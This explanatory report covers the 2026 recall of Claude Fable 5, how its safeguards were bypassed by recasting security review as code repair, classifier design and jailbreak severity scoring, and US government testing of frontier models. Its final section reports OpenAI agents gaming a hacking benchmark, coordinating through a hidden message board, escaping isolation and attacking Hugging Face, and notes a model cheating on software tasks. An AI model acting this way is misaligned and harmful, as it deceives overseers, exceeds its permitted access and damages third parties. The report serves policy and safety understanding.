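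Anthropic made the exclusion worse by initially requiring participants to keep their discoveries confidential. Critics objected that this could leave smaller organizations open to attack, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. In May, Anthropic changed the rules to let partners share findings with others, including regulators, open-source maintainers and other companies' security teams, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

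On June 2, after working with the US government and existing partners, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these organizations, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. But each had to meet security requirements before getting access, and they had at most seven days with the model before Fable 5 launched.

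Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. Admitting them all before launch would have been hard to distinguish from a public release, and every new partner or contractor adds another way for the model to leak. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply and qualify, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

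## Claude Fable 5: withdrawn three days after launch

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and shut it off for everyone on Friday evening. In between, researchers at Amazon found a way around part of its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. The model came back on July 1 with a stricter filter. Security experts and officials disagreed about whether the flaw was serious enough to justify these measures.

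### Testing before launch

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only Project Glasswing partners could use, so its safety for the public depended heavily on its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on the safeguards. The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past them.

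The results looked good. An outside bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One private tester sent Fable 5 single requests for help with hacking, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. UK AISI seems to have come closest to a universal jailbreak. On launch day, Anthropic reported that the institute had made progress toward one in "a brief initial testing window", without saying how brief. Anthropic also warned that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

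Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified government officials several times before the launch and they had not objected.

### From a private report to a recall

| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches |
| June 11, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about its researchers' report |
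| June 12, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an Anthropic source |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control directive |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
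| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. According to a Wall Street Journal account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and President Trump approved the decision soon afterwards. Amazon's motive is unclear, since it is a major investor in Anthropic. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that it is also unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic about the problem.

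US export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including noncitizens inside the country. The directive therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require the company to cut off Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

### How serious was the flaw?

The public descriptions of Amazon's report come mainly from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the work as ordinary repair. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could learn about the flaw from the answer. Anthropic says the model identified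 several flaws this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government's side is known mostly from unnamed sources. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive gave no details of the security concern. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, any gap in Fable 5's safeguards was worrying because it could expose the model's hacking ability. Another source complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and said the government would never have imposed the controls if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

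Anthropic responded by running the same tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried, at least eight, could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5.

Moussouris reached a similar conclusion in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, describing the behavior as the finding, fixing and testing that defenders do every day. Her opinion calls for some caution because Anthropic had sought it, but she also serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for the controls to end. Their support is weaker evidence about the flaw, because Moussouris appeared to be the only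 outside expert who had read the report. The signatories also stated that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model.

Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could find the flaws in the report. It doesn't show what Fable 5 could have found if someone had used the same technique on harder code. Amazon's tests used known and planted flaws, and those that Anthropic saw demonstrated were relatively simple. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but the tests it described all concerned the flaws in the report. Convincing evidence would require tests on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

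Political hostility may have played a part too. According to Kahn, a source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of reviewer might have helped bring on the controls. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the decision. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing the government's technical reasoning.

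### How the classifiers decide what to block

Classifiers check Fable 5's conversations for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities through distillation. If they flag a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks the classifiers missed.

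Hacking is difficult to block because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of how its hacking classifiers should handle four kinds of request.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorized break-in tests, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
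| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless as well as those that look dangerous. It calls this extra band the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer attacks through but blocks more legitimate work. Because attacks are rare, most of the blocked requests can be harmless. If one request in 10,000 came from an attacker, a classifier that caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1% of the other requests would block about 100 harmless requests for each attack.

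Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model. The margin catches more attacks and limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, because a trick that gets only slightly past the classifier unlocks something that was probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It considers a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, more serious, and a universal jailbreak the most serious.

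Anthropic considers the Amazon finding minor. This is reasonable for the flaws Fable 5 identified, since other models could find them too. It is harder to accept for the exploit demonstration, because Anthropic puts exploit writing in its high-risk category and says it blocks models from generating exploits automatically. The demonstration may have been useless to a real attacker, but it seems to be the kind of output the classifiers were meant to stop.

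### The fix and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it provides little evidence of how the classifier would handle a different one. To catch new jailbreaks sooner, Anthropic began inviting security researchers to submit them and setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

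Moussouris had predicted that the behavior could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about blocking this technique, but she was right about the loss of usefulness. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it gave no figure. Users had already complained about the first version, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

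In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that the organizations most in need of help would suffer most, because few will ever qualify for Mythos 5. They may lose little on simple repairs when Opus 4.8 takes over, since it found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. They probably lose more on difficult code, where a stronger model would be more useful.

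### Scoring a jailbreak

When Amazon reported its finding, the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, proposed four criteria. The right-hand column of the table applies them to what is publicly known about the Amazon finding.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
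| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers far beyond existing tools and speeds up even experts | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison tests are a fair guide |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or types of attack | Low to moderate: several flaws, but only one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little skill or effort to turn it into a working attack | Mixed: a simple request, followed by several manual steps |
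| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | High: it used ordinary language, and the press soon described it |

The draft combines the four scores into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) rating, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would get this lowest rating. If the same technique could also draw out hacking skills that only Mythos-class models have, the rating could be much higher because the technique is simple and public.

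Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Comparing with existing tools makes sense, since blocking one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But a developer with weak safeguards can then lower the scores of jailbreaks of other developers' models by making a dangerous ability easy to get. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it proposed the criteria after its own model had been withdrawn, though Amazon's participation is some protection against bias.

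In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks that resembles Anthropic's draft. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of CVSS, a standard scale for rating software flaws. A shared scale would let companies and officials argue about the same facts, but governments would still have to decide which score justifies a recall.

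### Whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak

According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30. Separately, a researcher had publicly claimed to have broken the model's safeguards. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's reply that some of the examples did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information already available elsewhere. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had used a bypass to get truly dangerous content.

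The best independent evidence came four weeks after the model's return. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, and neither model had been recalled as Fable 5 had.

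No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 appears to have become public since, and Trajectory Labs found none in its successor, Fable 5.1. This doesn't prove that none exists, because a criminal who found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Why so much testing missed it

Testers spent thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5, concentrating on the worst case, a universal jailbreak. Two days after launch, Amazon reported a finding that led to a dispute. Its researchers had tried a request that a working programmer might make. More hours of the same testing might still have missed what Amazon found, but a different group of testers might have found it in a few days.

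Finding the technique before launch would have given Anthropic time to adjust the classifier without withdrawing the model. But it would not have settled the argument about severity. Anthropic had expected narrow jailbreaks and launched anyway, relying on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the harm, so it might still have launched if it had known about this one.

There was also no agreed rule for deciding when a flaw justified a recall. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop new launches across the industry, because every company's safeguards have such weaknesses. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The conditions for restoring Fable 5 were just as unclear. Willison quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking,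 who said it might depend on an "attitude fix".

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Anthropic agreed as part of the eventual settlement to look for and address security risks, work with the government on later releases and report malicious activity. When the government imposed the controls on June 12, an unnamed person told Axios that they amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not defy the White House.

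### What the suspension cost

The public lost access to Fable 5 for almost 19 days. Anthropic said the model was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but this figure probably includes everyone who could have used it through some product, since the launch terms covered developers and paying subscribers. Subscribers were supposed to get Fable 5 at no extra cost for 14 days, until June 22, but lost about ten of those days. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in subscribers' plans for another week, for up to half of their weekly usage limits. Customers could still use Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, so they lost the difference in quality and the time it took to switch.

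Security teams also lost Mythos 5, although the alleged bypass concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. The first US organizations got it back after two weeks; according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, they operate and defend critical infrastructure. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners in the US and abroad. Partners could presumably use the older Mythos Preview, which the directive did not cover, and this would have reduced the harm to their work.

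Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the revenue lost or the flaws left unfixed during the suspension. The benefit is equally hard to measure because it depends on whether Anthropic's comparison holds for harder code. If it does, attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, and the suspension protected almost nobody. Otherwise, the government kept a stronger hacking tool out of reach for 19 days while Anthropic built a better filter. Neither side has reported an attack that used the technique.

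## US government testing: the CAISI agreements, the 30-day order and GPT-5.6

The US government has no licensing system for AI models, so it used export controls when it wanted Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. Its testing before launch depends on voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to the models that are best at hacking. Later that month, OpenAI withheld GPT-5.6 from the public at the government's request.

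### What developers give CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

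CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI can evaluate models before and after launch and do joint research with the companies. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

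The announcement mentions no minimum testing time and no right for CAISI to delay a launch. CAISI had one week each with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. NIST lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements, so the developer decides whether to change a model after a bad result.

CAISI is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of its official NIST web page. The change apparently followed an executive order of September 29, 2026, directing federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The center had its new name by October 28.

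CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The agency also looks for back doors and foreign influence in other countries' models, and it represents the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". Publishing a finding that an American model was dangerous would make that diplomatic work harder, which is a reason for someone else to check the agency's results.

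One example of what the center tests is chemistry. In October 2026, the data and testing company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership with the center that began in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. Experts selected 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and how to synthesize substances, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are realistic ones that a legitimate chemist or someone with bad intentions might ask, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests.

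Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model recognized that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered. Models refused no more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although Scale had expected them to. The scores don't show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, because making one takes more than knowing the answer to a chemistry question. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

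### Over forty evaluations, few of them public

By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its public reports on Chinese open-weight models had covered only five models by then, so most of its work had probably not reached the public. Developers sometimes report CAISI's conclusions about their own models, as Anthropic did when it redeployed Fable 5, but they choose what to disclose.

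CAISI has good reasons to keep some results private. Attackers could learn what to look for from a report on a model without safeguards, and developers might stop supplying such models if CAISI published everything. But neither reason prevents CAISI from publishing a short summary of how long it tested a model, which version it had and whether it found a serious problem.

The center is small for this job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny and reports that staff have left. According to the article, the center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Anthropic alone offered Project Glasswing partners free usage worth up to ten times the center's annual funding.

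CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026, the government fired a new director within days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the center still had no permanent director in November.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could now alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think a closer link to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could be right, since the White House might pay more attention to the center's findings and still prefer not to publish them.

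In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The center still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on the center's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the help that a model gives people beyond what they could do without it. Such guidance may improve other people's tests, but it doesn't give the public information about any particular model.

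### How 90 days became 30

A draft of the executive order that circulated in May 2026 would have asked developers to submit their strongest models for up to 90 days of government review before public release, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. Industry representatives objected that such a long review would slow their releases.

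Before the draft appeared, some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that decides whether a drug can be sold. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the draft and the final order both ruled out such a system. So the argument in May was about how long a voluntary review should last.

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, and several companies planned to send executives to the signing. He canceled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. On June 2 he signed, without a ceremony, a revised version that shortened the 90-day period to 30 days.

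Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result "a minor win for the tech industry" in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He considered the order otherwise much the same as earlier drafts, with several parts that the industry had complained about, including that the government would decide which models counted.

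The cut from 90 days to 30 may have been smaller than it looks, because the two periods end at different points. According to EDUCAUSE, the draft's 90 days ended at public release. The signed order's 30 days end when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be weeks before the public gets it.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Most of the order is about defending computer systems. Section 3 covers testing before launch, and the table breaks it down using the official text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

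| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Officials create a classified benchmark for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model" | Whether anyone outside government can check the benchmark |
| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered | What happens if a developer doesn't ask |
| 3(b)(ii) | Developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | Any minimum time, and the time between the partners' access and launch |
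| 3(b)(iii) | Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together | How they choose |
| 3(c) | Nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits | What the government can do under other laws |

The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave real help with biological weapons would not be covered. CAISI's agreements do extend to biology and chemistry, so the order did not make them redundant. But CAISI has little formal role in the order. The Treasury, the War Department through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the work. They must consult the director of NIST about the benchmark and framework, but Clause 3(a) does not list NIST among the bodies that the NSA director consults on the determination.

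"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so the government can get less time. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to trusted partners on October 1 and launch it on October 22. If the government gets the model on September 1, it has 30 days before the partners do and 51 before the public does. If it gets the model on September 28, it has three days before the partners do and 24 before the public does. The order allows both schedules, and it also allows the developer to release the model to the partners and the public on the same day.

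The order therefore doesn't set a minimum wait before launch. A developer that used the full 30 days would give the government 20 to 22 working days, which is about as long as is appropriate under the EU's code of practice. That would be much better than the one week CAISI had with Opus 4.6.

Clause 3(c) prevents officials from using Section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing system, but it doesn't limit their powers under other laws. Ten days after signing the order, the government used one of those powers, export control, to force Fable 5 off the market. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that thought officials had treated its model unfairly could not sue under it.

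Some of the defensive measures in Section 2 address problems that Project Glasswing had faced. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, check which ones are real and help distribute patches. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Without such help, these organizations could make little use of early access. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

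### The GPT-5.6 hold

OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 in June, before officials had finished designing the voluntary framework, which was due by August 1. The government asked OpenAI to hold back the general launch, and on June 26 the company opened a preview to approved customers only. After the government cleared the release, OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
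|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 3 | Four private red-team organizations get access to GPT-5.6 |
| June 12 | The government forces Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
| June 26 | OpenAI opens the preview to approved customers |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 launches |
| August 3 | A White House official says the testing details are final |

OpenAI planned further testing during the preview, which lasted 13 days. The extra days probably made some attacks harder by launch. It is much less clear what the government learned from them, because no official evaluation of GPT-5.6 appears to be public.

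Some of the best public evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol came from METR, which found that the model cheated on software tasks more than other public models. A business that lets Sol write code unsupervised needs to know this, since the model may pass a test without doing the work. But under the order's terms alone, the finding would have given the government no reason to delay clearing GPT-5.6, because the classified benchmark measures only hacking ability, and a model that cheats often is not necessarily good at hacking.

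The hold also shows a gap in the order's timetable. The 30 days end when trusted partners get a covered model, and the order sets no limit on how long a preview can last after that. If GPT-5.6's approved customers counted as trusted partners, the limit didn't cover its 13-day preview. The government could ask a developer to continue such a preview for months without breaching the order.

### How voluntary was it?

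The hold was formally voluntary, since no federal rule required OpenAI to accept the request. The administration describes its approach as collaboration with industry and promises in Section 1 of the order not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

OpenAI has also acted like a willing participant. In late July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House to discuss the details of the voluntary tests and OpenAI's upcoming models, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). By August, the company had publicly asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

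The timing suggests OpenAI also had reason to worry about refusing. The preview began two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, so even without an explicit threat, OpenAI could see what might happen if it launched against the government's wishes.

Still, the effect of the request is hard to judge. OpenAI has released other models in stages, including GPT-6 Astra, and might have begun with a preview anyway. The clearest evidence would be a case in which a developer refused such a request, launched on its own schedule and suffered no consequences, but no such case seems to be publicly known.

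So the request was voluntary in law but probably much less so in practice. Under informal pressure, a company can't point to a rule for when the review ends, and the public can't tell what the company had to show. A mandatory review would need a law, which some lawmakers have proposed, but that law could set the conditions for clearance.

### The unpublished framework

On Monday, August 3, two days after the deadline, a White House official said the administration had settled the details of its tests for hacking ability. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The official did not immediately explain what the government's tests would measure or how it would report the results.

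The next day, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. The companies had already seen a draft and sent back changes, but they could not scan or photograph the final document at the meeting. Even the participants therefore relied mostly on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that they agreed to the arrangement. Companies that were not invited did not know what the framework contained.

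The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

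Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on questions they had seen, and a public threshold might show foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. A developer with a model in training needs to know when to contact the government, which documents to bring and how long an answer will take. A small company that was not at the meeting has no obvious way to find out.

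Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and risks to national security, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art". If the term means "as good as the best current models", a model could drop out of coverage when a rival overtakes it, even though it could do as much damage as before.

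Open-weight models are exempt, according to three people familiar with the policy who spoke to Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The article noted that open models did not yet have the same advanced abilities as the top American ones. Open models do lag at any given moment, but in October 2026 the best one was only six to seven months behind in hacking. If the threshold stays where it is, open models will probably cross it within a year of the first covered closed model. They will do so without a review, even though nobody can withdraw them after release.

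A practical argument for the exemption is that much of the activity in open models is in China, and a Chinese company might well ignore a voluntary American framework that involves the NSA. But American companies, including Amazon, also publish open-weight models, and the exemption gives a developer that wants to avoid government review a reason to publish its weights.

The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly when an advanced model causes a real incident before its release, as an OpenAI agent did in July when it broke into Hugging Face. A developer that follows the framework can therefore give the government its model for 30 days without having to tell the public about such an incident.

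It was also unclear who the trusted partners would be. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that American allies outside the process had to guess how it would work. Britain had a concrete reason to worry, because US officials also asked developers in 2026 to keep models from UK testers.

### The NSA director's two roles

In October, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, criticized the order for leaving too much to one official. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, for example, the same office would keep applying it without noticing.

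The order doesn't make clear what the NSA director decides. Three departments jointly develop the benchmark and determine the threshold. The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, after consultation with other officials. This could mean the choice of the threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both. Liu reads it as both, which is probably how it works in practice, because the NSA is also one of the agencies that build the benchmark. If it means only the threshold, the order doesn't name anyone to decide about individual models.

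Liu proposes that the Defense Department pick one or more federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors of the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorize cloud services for federal use.

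The extra step would take time and money, which Liu considers manageable because the centers already work for the Defense Department. But those ties weaken the proposal, because the NSA is part of the department. A center that relies on the department for contracts would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but less independent of the official whose work it was checking. It could still find technical errors, which would be an improvement.

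Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. A hospital network or power company can't now find out whether it qualifies, and a company the government rejects can't show that officials were wrong. Early access to a strong hacking model has both security and commercial value. Without public criteria, the government could give that access to political allies and few people would be able to tell. NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the classified benchmark.

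### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, after further reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start a month before they have common standards to apply.

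None of these deadlines concerns testing before launch, so they neither guarantee outside testers a minimum number of days with a model nor make a launch depend on what anyone finds. An auditor examines how a company is run, for example whether it follows its own safety policy and whether its safety team can object to a release. An auditor could help testers indirectly by reporting, for example, that a company gave them three days with a model after promising three weeks. But an audit provides little information about a model that the company finishes after the audit ends.

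The companies will also choose and presumably pay their auditors, so they could shop around, as Brundage and colleagues warned. Common standards for internal controls would make this harder only if they also covered what auditors may access and publish.

The accord and CAISI's agreements cover different groups of companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement but is not among the six companies with December deadlines. Meta and Nvidia are among the six but were not in the agreements CAISI announced in 2024 and May 2026. Nvidia mainly makes chips, but Meta builds frontier models, and an auditor's visit to Meta would not give CAISI time to test them.

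## Harm before launch: break-ins during testing and models held back in 2026

In July 2026, while US officials were still working out how to test models before launch, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Over the next two months, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models, and UK AISI reported that a model it was testing had tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Most of the models involved were not public, so a rule about launches would not have covered them.

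### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents, which use software tools to work by themselves, on 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off the classifiers that block hacking. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have no solution.

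Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages on an internal OpenAI service and reach the internet through it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched on July 9, two days before the attack began.

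The attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check their methods too. OpenAI's version did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined in, although agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. A few refused.

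OpenAI's agents gained extensive control over parts of Hugging Face's systems and accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, by which time the agents had also broken into its research systems. It linked this activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disclosed its role on July 21. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this behavior was.

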